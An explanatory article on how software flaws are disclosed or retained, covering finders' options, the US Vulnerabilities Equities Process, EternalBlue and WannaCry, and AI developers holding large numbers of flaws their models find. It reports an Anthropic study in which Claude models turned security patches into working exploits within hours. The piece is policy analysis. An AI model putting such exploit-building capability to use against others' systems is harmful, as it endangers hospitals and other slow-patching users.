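# Who decides what happens to a software flaw: vulnerability disclosure, government equities processes, and flaws found by AI developers

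## What can be done with a newly found software flaw

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or in a protocol (the rules by which programs exchange data) that lets someone do what the designers meant to forbid. Vulnerability disclosure means telling other people about a flaw. Whoever finds one has to decide whom to tell, how much to tell them and when. This decision matters because the same information can be used to repair the software or to break into it. Governments have written formal procedures for making it, and security researchers have developed customs and deadlines. Since 2025, the companies that build AI models have also needed rules, because their models find thousands of flaws in other people's software.

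### The life of one flaw

In a hypothetical case, three volunteers (the maintainers) look after an open-source file server, a program that stores documents and sends them to anyone on the network who gives a valid password. A company (the vendor) builds the program into a storage box that it sells to hospitals, which use it to keep scans and patient records. One maintainer adds a feature but forgets a check, and for six years nobody notices that a stranger can get in without a password by sending the server a malformed request.

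Nothing has to go visibly wrong for this to count as a vulnerability. The definition in CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* covers any condition or behaviour that allows someone to violate a security policy, even a policy that nobody wrote down. (CERT/CC is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that mediates between people who find flaws and people who fix them. CVD stands for coordinated vulnerability disclosure: reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it, and publishing only after a fix or an agreed time.)

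In the seventh year, a researcher notices that the check is missing. The flaw is a zero-day, a vulnerability not yet known to the people who could fix it. She has a proof of concept, a short input that crashes the server on demand. The crash shows that she has located the mistake and knows what triggers it. She does not yet have an exploit, meaning a working method or program that uses the flaw. Turning the crash into control of the machine takes more work, sometimes a great deal more.

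The finder writes to the maintainers, who then triage the flaw, which means checking whether it is real and how severe it is. Severity is usually rated low, medium, high or critical, and the rating is a matter of judgement. On the public dashboard where the AI company Anthropic (2026) tracks flaws found by its Claude models, one finding can carry separate ratings from Claude, an outside security firm and the maintainer. Once the flaw is public, it normally gets a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue that gives each known vulnerability an identifier. The US standards institute NIST used to add its own severity score to every CVE. It stopped in April 2026, after submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and NIST (2026) now promises prompt analysis only for entries that meet its priority criteria. According to figures from the security firm VulnCheck, reported in *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen,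 2026), attackers exploit a steady share of about 1.4% of flaws, but it is hard to know in advance which ones.

The maintainers then write a patch, a change to the code that puts the missing check back. The patch doesn't protect a hospital until the vendor has tested it in its storage box and shipped an update, and the hospital has installed that update, perhaps on a machine that doctors need day and night. Some hospitals install it within days, while others wait for the next maintenance window or never learn that the box contains the file server.

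### Why a patch gives the flaw away

Once a patch is out, an attacker who had never heard of the flaw can easily find it by comparing the old version of the program with the new one. The changed lines show him where the check was missing, and from there he can work out a request that exploits the flaw. This also works on commercial software whose source code is secret, though it is harder because he has to compare the compiled programs. Security people call a flaw at this stage an N-day, and they call the period when a patch exists but some machines lack it the patch gap.

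For a long time the gap was tolerable because the work was slow and few people could do it. The WannaCry worm of 2017 struck 59 days after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used. Attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of the 25 N-days that the security firm Mandiant analysed in 2020. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) uses both figures as a baseline to show how far AI has cut the time. The team, at Anthropic, gave several Claude models 18 security patches for the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. Each model received the changed code, the name of the component, a severity rating and a copy of the program from before and after the fix, but not the original bug report. Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the test, produced working crashes for 14 of the 18 and full exploits for eight. The first exploit took just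 under an hour. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had put the fix for that flaw in its public code repository 18 days before it shipped the corrected browser.

The test covered only Firefox's JavaScript engine, and an attacker would still have to find targets and deliver the exploit without being detected. But Firefox is close to the best case for defenders because it downloads updates automatically. Given 21 patches for the core of Windows and no source code, the same model built eight complete exploits for about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and the model caused at least a crash with 13 of those 14.

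Open-source projects have particular difficulty keeping flaws secret because they discuss and merge fixes in public, often before a release is ready. Anil Madhavapeddy argues, in an article summarised in InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), that AI agents can turn these public clues into working exploits, so agreeing to keep a flaw secret until it is patched gives less protection than it used to. The systems that are slowest to be patched are likely to suffer most. Xiao and colleagues name medical devices and industrial controls among the systems that N-days (flaws already publicly known) have historically hurt, because many run firmware that only the vendor can change or cannot go offline outside fixed hours.

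### What the finder can do

At first, only the researcher who discovered the flaw knows about it. CERT/CC reduces the disclosure process to two questions that everyone involved keeps asking: what should I do about this, and who else needs to know what, and when? At this stage, the researcher can answer them in at least seven ways.

The finder can publish everything at once. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* gives the argument that users deserve to know the full extent of a product's faults and can then demand action from the vendor, while other researchers get enough detail to confirm the finding. A hospital with a good technician can take the affected server off the network that afternoon. But attackers get the same details at the same moment, and hospitals without such a technician remain at risk until a patch arrives. The finder can instead withhold the exploit and technical details and publish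 only what users need to protect themselves. If there is nothing they can do, the announcement mainly helps attackers.

The researcher can report the flaw privately and leave the timing to the maintainers. This gives them time to write a proper fix, spares the vendor public embarrassment, and protects the hospitals using the software if the fix comes. If it doesn't, the hospitals go on running a vulnerable server without knowing it, and she has no way to press the maintainers. Some vendors also have no one assigned to read such reports. In July 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, with the National Security Agency and partners in Japan and the Netherlands, was still explaining to organisations how to set up a channel for them, in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026).

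A finder can put pressure on a vendor by setting a deadline. She reports the flaw privately and says she will publish it on a certain date, commonly 90 days away, a practice that Google's Project Zero team did much to spread. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* distinguishes dates the finder imposes from dates she negotiates with the vendor, and uses "coordinated" only for negotiated dates. Deadlines most help users whose vendor would otherwise delay a patch, but those users also suffer if the date comes before the patch does, which may well happen when the maintainers are a few volunteers with day jobs.

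Another option is to tell only selected defenders. The vendor might warn its own customers, or the researcher might tell only the largest hospital groups. They can then protect themselves early, but everyone else remains as vulnerable as before and faces the added risk that the information leaks. CERT/CC observes that a leak becomes more likely with each additional party told and each additional week of secrecy. This approach often fails for open-source software because nobody has a complete list of who runs it.

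The researcher can also tell a government. In July 2026 the Trump administration said it had begun accepting reports of flaws itself, according to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). A government can warn hospitals and press a slow vendor in ways a lone researcher cannot. It can also retain the flaw, which means keeping it secret from those who could fix it, usually so that it can use the flaw itself. Who gains therefore depends on which office ends up with the report, and hospitals bear the risk if it is an intelligence service. The researcher has no say in which office that is.

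The finder can also sell the flaw. Brokers buy exploits and resell them, mostly to governments and to companies that make spyware for them. Of 42 zero-days that Google tracked in 2025, it attributed 18 to commercial spyware vendors and 15 to state espionage groups, according to Decipher's *Google* (2026). Crowdfense, a broker in Dubai, offers up to $7 million for a way into an iPhone that needs no action by the owner, and up to $5 million for the Android equivalent, ForkLog reports. These exploits are valuable because the vendor doesn't know about the flaw, and a patch destroys most of that value. The finder, the broker and the buyer all gain, while the product's users bear a risk they didn't agree to.

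A seller also loses control of where the exploit goes next. Peter Williams, a manager at a US defence contractor, stole eight exploit components that his employer meant to sell only to the US government and selected allies. He sold them to a Russian broker for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, with further payments for technical support. In February 2026 a court sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. By then the broker had resold the tools to unauthorised buyers, according to US Treasury officials cited in eSecurity Planet's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Brokerage*.

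The last option is to keep the flaw secret. A criminal may do this to rob hospitals, or an intelligence service to read someone's files. In both cases the holder gets all the benefit and leaves users with all the risk. Other finders don't plan to use the flaw, but stay quiet in the hope that nobody with bad intentions will learn of it. CERT/CC notes that data on the results are hard to get because these flaws are hidden by definition. Staying quiet only works if nobody else finds the flaw, and other people can find it too.

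### Equities

The choice is harder inside a government because several agencies have conflicting interests in it. American officials call these interests equities. In 2017 the White House sorted them into four groups: defensive; intelligence, law enforcement and operational; commercial; and international partnerships. An equities process is a fixed procedure for weighing these interests and deciding whether to disclose or retain a flaw.

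Suppose the researcher reports the file-server flaw to her government. The agency that protects civilian networks wants a patch released immediately because hospitals run the server. The intelligence service discovers that a foreign weapons laboratory keeps its drawings on the same product, and a patch would close what may be the service's only way in. The trade ministry worries that the vendor may lose foreign customers if they learn that the vendor's own government knew about the flaw and said nothing. The foreign ministry is concerned about hospitals in allied countries, which may also run the server.

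These agencies can agree completely on how the flaw works and how severe it is, and still disagree about what to do, because an easy, reliable way past the password is both a serious danger to the hospitals and a valuable tool for the spies. The government can't fix only the hospitals' copy, because the laboratory runs the same code and a warning wide enough to reach every hospital would probably reach the laboratory too.

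The balance can also change while an agency keeps the flaw secret. If a hostile service independently finds the same flaw, the danger to the hospitals rises sharply while the value of spying on the laboratory stays about the same, and the agency may have no way of knowing about the discovery. CERT/CC usually treats evidence that someone is already exploiting a flaw as a strong reason to disclose it sooner. The two sides are also not equally represented in the decision. The intelligence service can describe what it expects to collect, but the hospitals do not know that the question has come up, so someone else has to speak for them.

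### Holding flaws without choosing to

All of this assumes a finder with one flaw and time to think about it. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that by 13 November 2026 the world's public count of new vulnerabilities for the year had passed 100,000, more than double the total for 2025, and that a spate of outages at large organisations suggested hurried patching was itself breaking things. A single AI model can find thousands of zero-days within weeks, as Anthropic learned with Claude Mythos Preview, which is faster than people can check or repair them. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a human researcher generally confirms each finding before it is reported, and the company tries to agree on a pace with a project before sending it a large batch. These rules help keep small volunteer teams from being overwhelmed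 by unchecked reports, but they also create a queue. While a finding waits, the developer holds an undisclosed flaw in someone else's software. It has to decide which findings to report first, which of its staff may see the rest and how to protect them from theft. A hospital running the file server is in the same danger whether the holder intends to use the flaw or just hasn't reported it yet.

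## The US Vulnerabilities Equities Process

US government agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to report a flaw they know about or keep it for use in spying, policing and military operations. The process dates from 2010, and its existence was classified until 2014. Since November 2017 it has run under a public charter that sets out the agencies involved, the steps they take and the questions they must consider, but the decisions themselves stay secret.

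### A policy that most agencies ignored

In January 2008 President George W. Bush signed a classified directive on cybersecurity that required, among other tasks, a plan for using the government's offensive capabilities to help defend American systems. The planners had to account for the agencies' conflicting interests, or "equities". Several agencies already had their own ways of settling such conflicts, but no process covered the whole government. A new policy, which took effect on 16 February 2010, was meant to fill that gap.

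The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, later sued to see it. EFF first received a copy of the U.S. government's *Commercial and Government Information Technology and Industrial Control Product or System Vulnerabilities* (2015) with its secrecy markings struck through and many passages blacked out. A fuller version followed in 2016.

This early version already contained most of today's process. An agency that found a flaw had to submit it for review before telling anyone outside the government. The National Security Agency (NSA) both breaks into foreign networks and protects American ones, and its defensive half, the Information Assurance Directorate, served as secretariat. The secretariat circulated cases, kept records, and had to stay neutral even when the NSA had a stake. Experts from the agencies concerned discussed the flaw and made a recommendation. An Equities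 Review Board of senior officials then ratified it or, if the experts could not agree, decided by majority vote. The losing side could appeal, but the name of the body that would hear the appeal is redacted.

The policy's stated aim was to serve the government's own missions, from information assurance to military operations. The secretariat had to write an annual report for the participating agencies but did not have to share it with Congress or the public. Once civil-liberties groups could read the policy, they objected that the process had no representative of the public and no outside oversight.

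For the first few years, most agencies did not follow the policy. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told the journalist Kim Zetter that between 2010 and 2013 the NSA internally reviewed the flaws it found (Zero Day, *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*). He said cases were not sent to the National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum for security policy, and nobody there was making the other agencies take part.

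### Heartbleed and Daniel's questions

In April 2014 researchers revealed a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that websites use to encrypt their traffic. The flaw, which became known as Heartbleed, let a stranger read pieces of a server's memory that could include passwords and secret keys. It had been in the code since 2012. Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about it for at least two years and had kept it secret to collect intelligence.

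The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, denied the report. It said the agencies had learned of Heartbleed when the public did and would have disclosed such a severe flaw if they had known earlier. To support the denial, ODNI revealed that the government had a formal process for such decisions and that it leaned towards disclosure, but did not mention that most agencies had been ignoring the process.

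Two and a half weeks later, in *Heartbleed*, a post on the White House website, Daniel (2014) listed what he wanted to know whenever an agency proposed to withhold a flaw. To assess the danger, he asked how widely core internet infrastructure, other critical systems, the economy and national security systems depended on the vulnerable product, whether the risk was significant if nobody patched the flaw, and how much harm a hostile state or criminal group could do with it. He also asked how likely someone else was to find the flaw, and whether the government would notice if they were exploiting it. To assess the case for secrecy, he asked how badly the government needed the intelligence, whether it could get it another way, and whether it could use the flaw briefly and then disclose it. He also wanted to know whether a patch or some other protection was possible.

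Daniel called these considerations and said there were no hard and fast rules for combining them. He wrote that disclosure was in the national interest in most cases, and that a huge stockpile of secret flaws would leave Americans unprotected. But giving up the use of secret flaws altogether could mean missing intelligence about a terrorist attack, or about worse flaws that others were already using. He also said that his office had "re-invigorated" the existing policy that spring, a mild description given what he later told Zetter. The Christian Science Monitor's *Heartbleed* went further, reporting that officials described a new evaluation process that would begin soon.

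The Harvard law professor Goldsmith (2014), in *Thoughts on White House Statement on Cyber Vulnerabilities*, called the statement admirable but thought it implied a weaker policy than the president's review group had recommended. That group, which Obama appointed after Edward Snowden's leaks about NSA surveillance, wanted agencies to use zero-days only in rare instances, briefly and for high-priority intelligence. Disclosing "the majority" of flaws is a much weaker requirement, since an agency could meet it while keeping four out of ten secret.

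### The charter of 2017

In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published NSA hacking tools, one of which helped the WannaCry worm spread. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) presents the new charter as the Trump administration's response to the calls for openness that followed. Rob Joyce, who had run the NSA's hacking unit before he took over Daniel's post, released the charter on 15 November 2017. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) quotes his argument that retained flaws let the government pursue "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked". He also argued that weighing the risks and benefits was a vital federal responsibility. New America's Open Technology Institute, a reform group that had long called the process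 highly secretive, welcomed the release in *OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (2017).

The 2017 charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, changed the declared priority to the public's interest in cybersecurity and the protection of the internet, critical infrastructure and the economy. Agencies are to disclose a flaw unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security, so on paper an agency that wants secrecy has to justify it.

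### From discovery to decision

Suppose an analyst at an intelligence agency, rather than an outside researcher, had noticed the missing password check in the hospitals' file server. Her agency must submit the flaw if it is "newly discovered" and "not publicly known". A flaw counts as newly discovered if it was found since the original policy took effect in February 2010. Agencies may submit older flaws but don't have to.

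The process doesn't cover publicly known flaws, and the charter counts a flaw as publicly known if information about it is in the public domain or the vendor is aware of it. So if a researcher has privately reported a flaw to the vendor, an agency can use it without any review before a patch is released, and can keep using it afterwards against machines whose owners haven't installed the patch. The process also excludes configuration mistakes and devices that have no security features by design.

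If the flaw qualifies, the agency sends the secretariat, which is still the NSA, a description, a list of the affected products and a recommendation. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, which then have five business days to say whether they have an interest in the flaw and whether they agree with the recommendation. In this case, the Department of Homeland Security would probably object to keeping the flaw secret, because hospitals run the server. Experts from both sides then have seven business days to agree on what to do. If they can't, they write up the options for the Equities Review Board.

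The board meets monthly, or sooner if it must. Its members come from ten departments and agencies:

- the Office of Management and Budget;
- the Office of the Director of National Intelligence;
- the Treasury;
- the State Department;
- the Justice Department, including the FBI;
- the Department of Homeland Security;
- the Energy Department;
- the Defense Department, including the NSA and Cyber Command;
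- the Commerce Department;
- the Central Intelligence Agency.

Other agencies can join when a case affects them. An official on the NSC staff directs the whole process.

The board tries to reach consensus and otherwise votes. A vote produces a preliminary result, which becomes final unless an agency with an interest in the flaw contests it. Contested results go to the NSC's committees. Even without an appeal, a disputed case can take about two months from submission to when the vendor learns of the flaw, if it is submitted just after a board meeting.

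The board can also choose outcomes between full disclosure and full secrecy. It can have hospitals told how to protect themselves without revealing what is wrong, or share the details with US agencies and allied governments at a classified level. It can let an agency keep the flaw but limit its use. It can also inform the vendor by "indirect means", a phrase nobody has explained in public. None of these options fully resolves a case like the file server, but they let the board reduce the danger without giving up all the intelligence.

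When the board chooses disclosure, the agency that submitted the flaw should tell the vendor within seven business days if it can, or it may ask another agency to do so. The submitting agency should then check what the vendor does. If the vendor refuses to fix the flaw or moves too slowly for the risk, the government can take other steps to protect users, but the process sets no deadline for a fix and no date for publishing the flaw.

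The board reviews a decision to retain a flaw every year until it discloses the flaw or the flaw becomes public or stops mattering. If an agency learns that criminals or a foreign state are exploiting a retained flaw, it must notify the secretariat, and according to Zero Day the board members then have one business day to decide whether to disclose it. This only helps if somebody notices the attack, which is why Daniel had put the chance of noticing on his list.

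### What the agencies weigh

The charter sorts the considerations into the four groups of equities, of which the defensive group is by far the longest. In that group, agencies first consider where and how widely people use the product, how many products or versions contain the flaw, and whether attackers would be likely to exploit it if they knew about it. They then consider what access an attacker needs beforehand, whether the flaw is enough to cause harm or works only in combination with others, and how likely attackers are to find it or buy it.

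Agencies next consider the consequences: how much users rely on the product's security, how severe the flaw is and what an attacker would gain from it. They must also ask how likely adversaries are to find the flaw by studying a patch, and whether enough government offices, businesses and consumers would install the patch to offset the harm of revealing the flaw to attackers. The last defensive questions are about protection. Agencies ask whether a change of settings or ordinary good practice can reduce the risk, whether the vendor will produce a patch that works, how soon people will install it, and what share of machines will still lack it after a year, or forever. They also ask whether the government or other defenders could detect someone exploiting the flaw.

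The questions about patching can support either disclosing a flaw or keeping it secret. Hospitals that patch slowly are in more danger than others if a hostile state finds the flaw independently, which favors disclosure. But a patch also reveals the flaw to every attacker while many of those hospitals remain open to attack. An agency that wants to keep a flaw in a medical device secret can make this second argument in good faith.

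The second group covers intelligence, law enforcement and operations. Agencies consider whether the flaw can support intelligence collection, cyber operations or evidence gathering, how well it works, and how useful it has been and might become. They also consider whether it has special value against hackers, against high-priority intelligence or military targets, or for protecting soldiers and civilians. Finally, they consider whether they could get the same benefit in other ways and whether disclosure would reveal a source or method.

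The only question in the commercial group is how the government's relations with industry would be affected if its knowledge of the flaw came out. The only question in the international group is how its relations with other countries would be affected. Harm to the vendor's customers is considered under the defensive heading, but no question specifically covers harm to hospitals in allied countries.

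These lists have no direct counterpart to Daniel's suggestion of using a flaw briefly and then disclosing it, although the board can impose such limits. There is also no scale for combining the answers. The charter calls for "rational, objective methodologies" that consider how common a product is, how much people rely on it and how severe the flaw is. Katie Moussouris, who worked on security strategy at Microsoft and now runs the firm Luta Security, doubts that such a method exists. She told Zetter that Microsoft could count its direct customers but struggled to work out how many resellers had built the same code into medical devices, banking machines or infrastructure. In the file-server case, an agency that counted only downloads of the open-source program would miss every hospital that bought it as part of a storage device.

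Her objection still allows rough judgements, since a flaw in a program that half the internet runs is plainly worse than one in a discontinued industrial controller. But it means that in a close case the agencies are comparing a specific expected benefit with a harm they can barely estimate, and the people describing the benefit are usually the ones who found the flaw.

### The exceptions and the San Bernardino iPhone

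Under the charter, the board does not review a flaw if an agreement with a company or foreign government restricts what the US government may do with it, such as a non-disclosure agreement with a seller or a memorandum of understanding with a foreign intelligence service. An agency must still report such flaws to the head of the process, and the other members learn how many each agency has excluded. Flaws found during security research or while responding to an attack also skip the review if the plan is to disclose them quickly.

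The best-known purchase happened under the 2010 policy, before the charter. In December 2015 two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone 5c that one of them had used, but did not have the passcode. The phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses. In February 2016 a court ordered Apple to write software that would remove this protection. Apple refused, arguing that such a tool would endanger all its customers. The dispute ended in late March, when the Justice Department told the court that an outside party had provided a way into the phone.

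Apple wanted to know what the flaw was, and the obvious way to tell it was through the VEP. In April a senior FBI official, Amy Hess, announced that the bureau would not submit the method for review. She explained that the FBI had paid for a way to open the phone but had not bought the rights to the technical details, so it lacked the information a review would need. This reason differed from a promise of secrecy but had the same effect. The FBI had settled the question of disclosure when it chose what to buy, before any other agency could raise it.

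The Washington Post reported in 2021 that the seller was Azimuth Security, a small Australian company, and that the FBI paid $900,000. The method relied partly on a flaw in code from Mozilla and stopped working soon afterwards, when Mozilla changed that code in a routine update.

A full review might well have let the FBI keep the method for a while. The investigation was serious, and the method required physical possession of the phone, so it put ordinary users in much less danger than a flaw that works over the internet. But Homeland Security and Commerce could have asked how many other phones the method opened, and whether the flaw in Mozilla's code affected anything besides iPhones.

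Defenders of the exceptions say that removing them would be worse. They argue that a company that sells exploits won't deal with a customer who may report the flaw to the vendor, and that foreign services won't share flaws if the US government can disclose them without asking. The government would then lose the intelligence, and the flaws would remain just as dangerous because others would still have them.

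This is a good argument for honouring existing agreements, but a weaker one for signing new ones freely. According to Zero Day, a seller wants a non-disclosure agreement when the sale is not exclusive and it hopes to sell the same flaw to other customers. Because other buyers can get these flaws, the risk to the public is likely to be higher than for a flaw an agency found in its own laboratory. Yet the purchased flaw may skip the ten-agency review that the laboratory's flaw goes through. The government could negotiate or pay extra for a right to disclose after a set period, but whether it does so is not public.

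### What the numbers show

Officials have repeatedly said that the government discloses more than 90% of the flaws that go through the process. In 2015, the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review and affected products made or used in the United States. Vendors had fixed some of the others before the NSA told them, so the share it deliberately kept was less than 9%.

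Outsiders can infer little about the size of the stockpile from a percentage without a total. A 90% disclosure rate means ten retained flaws if agencies reviewed 100, and 100 if they reviewed 1,000. Every flaw also counts the same, whether it crashes an obscure program or gives access to most of the world's office computers, so an agency could disclose hundreds of minor flaws and keep all the useful ones. The percentage excludes flaws that skipped the review under an exception, and it doesn't show when the others were disclosed. Reuters reported in 2015, citing former officials, that the NSA often used flaws in its own operations before telling the vendor.

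Congress asked for better figures in December 2019. A provision now in Title 50 of the U.S. Code requires the Director of National Intelligence to send the congressional intelligence committees a classified report every year, giving the number of flaws submitted for review, the number disclosed to vendors or the public, and the number excluded under the exceptions, by category. An unclassified appendix must give the number disclosed and the number known to have been patched. In 2022 Congress also required that the appendix be published.

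The first published count of disclosed flaws appeared in January 2025, when Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon posted the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* on his website. The document is less than a page long. The government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023, which ended that September. Of these, 29 were new submissions, and the board had retained the other ten in earlier years before reconsidering them.

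Those ten confirm that the yearly review sometimes changes a decision. The public doesn't know how long agencies had held them or why the board changed its mind. Zetter points out that if the reason was that someone else had begun exploiting them, knowing this would help outsiders judge how risky it is to keep flaws secret.

The breakdown also allows a rough check on the 90% claim. If the 29 new disclosures were more than 90% of that year's new cases, the board retained at most three. At that rate, it would take more than three years to accumulate the ten older flaws it released. The board may have released several years' holdings at once, or earlier years may have brought many more cases. Agencies may also retain more flaws than the 90% claim implies, or the 90% may include flaws they disclose only after years of use. The classified reports presumably contain the yearly total that would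 settle this, and publishing it would not reveal how anyone found a particular flaw.

The appendix has no figure for patches, although the law requires one. ODNI says the intelligence agencies do not collect this information. That is hard to reconcile with the charter, under which the agency that reports a flaw should follow up with the vendor and tell the secretariat if the vendor is slow to act. Agencies outside the intelligence community can also report flaws, so someone else in government may have the information. The official count covers only reports to vendors, which do not by themselves protect the software's users.

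Zetter found no published appendix for any year before fiscal 2023, although the duty to report dates back to 2018. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published count for any later year either.

### Who runs it, and under what law

The NSA's double role has bothered critics since the 2010 policy came out. As secretariat, it circulates the cases and keeps the records, including those of disputes in which it wants to retain a flaw. The original arrangement at least gave this job to the agency's defensive half, but the NSA merged that half with its spying side in 2016, and the charter assigns the job simply to the NSA.

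However, the secretariat has no extra vote and answers to the director of the process on the NSC staff. The NSA also has people who understand these flaws and are cleared to discuss them, which the Commerce Department would struggle to match. The NSA doesn't always argue for secrecy. Jason Healey of Columbia University and Daniel (2026) recall in *After the Flood* that some flaws were so dangerous that the NSA's own hackers wanted to disclose them. During the years when most agencies ignored the policy, only the NSA conducted reviews.

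Moving the secretariat elsewhere would therefore remove an obvious conflict of interest without necessarily changing many decisions. How the agencies vote matters more, but the votes are secret. An aide to Wyden told Zetter that the public does not know how many decisions are unanimous, how often offensive agencies outvote defensive ones, or how many final decisions are made on appeal. Wyden's office also does not think the classified reports give the committees enough information to supervise the process.

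In May 2017, days after WannaCry, Senators Brian Schatz, a Democrat, and Ron Johnson, a Republican, introduced the Protecting our Ability to Counter Hacking (PATCH) Act. Members of both parties sponsored a companion bill in the House. The act would have established the review board by law, so that a president could not abolish it by memo, and would have required regular reports on its work. The Secretary of Homeland Security or a deputy would have chaired the board, which would have put a mainly defensive department in charge. Neither chamber voted on the bill, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2019.

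The argument for leaving the VEP as a policy is that the executive branch can adapt it quickly and keep sensitive details out of legislation. Joyce's charter seemed to support this view, since it came out six months after the bill and provided some of the openness the bill's sponsors wanted. But the same administration or the next can also withdraw that openness. The charter put the White House cybersecurity coordinator, or an equivalent successor, in charge of the process. In May 2018, six months after Joyce released the charter, national security adviser John Bolton abolished the coordinator's job.

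Healey told Zetter that the 90% figure was one of the few places where a White House could set how much it favoured defence over offence. He worries that a president who wanted more hacking operations could reverse the default, so that agencies keep a flaw unless there is a reason to disclose it. In September 2026, he and Daniel argued that the process must change in any case, because AI will find many more flaws.

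The 2019 law would not prevent such a reversal. It requires an intelligence agency to tell the congressional committees within 30 days if it significantly changes how it decides which flaws to submit. The text of that requirement does not clearly cover a new instruction to the board about how to judge the flaws it receives.

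## WannaCry, and how often a secret flaw is found again

In May 2017 WannaCry, a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to the next), spread around the world through a Windows flaw that the NSA had kept secret for years. It remains the best-known case of a retained flaw harming the public. That harm began with a theft from the NSA, but the usual argument for keeping a flaw secret depends on how often someone else independently finds the same flaw, which is called rediscovery. If rediscovery is rare, secrecy does the public little harm. Two research teams published conflicting estimates of the rediscovery rate in 2017, and both gathered their data before AI models could search code for flaws.

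### How the NSA lost EternalBlue

EternalBlue was the NSA's name for a tool that broke into Windows computers through the part of the system that shares files over a network. It needed no password and no mistake by the user. The agency used it for more than five years, according to *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a Washington Post story that the Daily Herald reprinted. Former employees told the Post that some officials had discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to reveal to Microsoft. One feared that the whole Defense Department would be vulnerable if a target discovered the tool and turned it against the United States, as IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?* recounts.

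Those five years began no later than early 2012, when the NSA was still reviewing the flaws it held internally. It is not publicly known whether other agencies ever had a say on EternalBlue.

In August 2016 the Shadow Brokers posted a first batch of NSA tools, which exploited products from companies such as Cisco and Fortinet. Fortune (2016) reported that some officials suspected a leaker like Edward Snowden and others suspected a Russian break-in at NSA headquarters, but that the leaders of the FBI investigation came to discount both theories. Nobody has publicly established how the group got the tools.

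When the NSA learned that the thieves had EternalBlue too, it privately warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. Microsoft rated the flaw critical but did not say who had reported it. Goodin writes in *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft* that NSA officials failed to tell the public how severe the flaw was. Companies deciding which of that month's patches to install first therefore didn't know that thieves had a working exploit for it. The Shadow Brokers published the exploit on 14 April.

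### WannaCry and NotPetya

WannaCry struck on 12 May. It encrypted the files on each computer it reached and demanded at least $300 in bitcoin to restore them. SC Magazine's *Global outcry following NSA's handling of hacking tool which led to WannaCry* reported more than 300,000 infected computers, and Fortune (2017) reported infections in at least 150 countries. Hospitals in England turned away ambulances and cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and the British health department later put the cost to the health service at £92 million. The risk-modelling firm Cyence estimated the worldwide cost at $4 billion. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, noticed that the worm looked up a certain web address before running. He registered the address, and most new infections stopped. The US government later blamed North Korea for the attack.

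NotPetya followed on 27 June. Russian military hackers hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and from there it spread into the networks of multinational companies. It looked like ransomware, but paying did not bring the files back. The shipping company Maersk had to rebuild thousands of computers and estimated its losses at up to $300 million. A White House assessment put the total damage at more than $10 billion. NotPetya used EternalBlue and a second stolen NSA exploit, but it also collected passwords from the memory of infected machines, so a single unpatched computer could give it a way into patched ones.

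### Did keeping the flaw cause the damage?

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed the government's practice of "stockpiling" flaws. He compared the leak to the US military having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen. On this view, the NSA could have prevented the damage by telling Microsoft about the flaw in 2012. Most computers would then have had the patch long before 2017, and the exploit would have been worth much less to a thief. The NSA had also done the hard work of turning the flaw into a reliable tool, so the attackers only had to adapt it.

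The NSA's defenders reply that the patch was already out and the worm spread through machines whose owners had not installed it. Some ran Windows XP, for which Microsoft offered no free patch until the attack was under way, but most infected machines ran Windows 7, which had had a patch since March. An earlier report would not have protected everyone. Ablon and Bogart (2017) note in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* that nearly a million machines still carried the Conficker worm six years after Microsoft fixed the flaw it used.

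The reply is right that victims and their suppliers could have prevented much of the damage, but two months' warning is not as good as five years'. Hospitals that need months to test an update would have had time to install one released in 2012. The reply is also weaker for NotPetya, because a firm could patch nearly all its computers and still lose them. One former official called what the NSA learned through EternalBlue "unreal", but no one outside the government can weigh that against the damage.

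Each time an agency exploits a flaw, it also risks showing the target how the attack works. In 2019 the security firm Symantec reported that a Chinese group had started using versions of NSA tools in March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers published anything. Symantec thought the group might have rebuilt them from traffic it captured during an NSA attack.

### The certificate flaw of January 2020

On 14 January 2020 Microsoft patched a flaw that the NSA had chosen to report. The flaw was in the part of Windows that checks digital certificates, the electronic credentials that show who made a program or who runs a website. An attacker could forge a certificate so that a malicious program appeared to come from a trusted company. For the first time, the NSA let Microsoft publicly name it as the finder of a flaw, and it published its own advisory urging organisations to patch at once. Microsoft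 had seen no attacks using the flaw before it released the patch, but outside researchers built working demonstrations of an attack within about two days, so users had little time to update.

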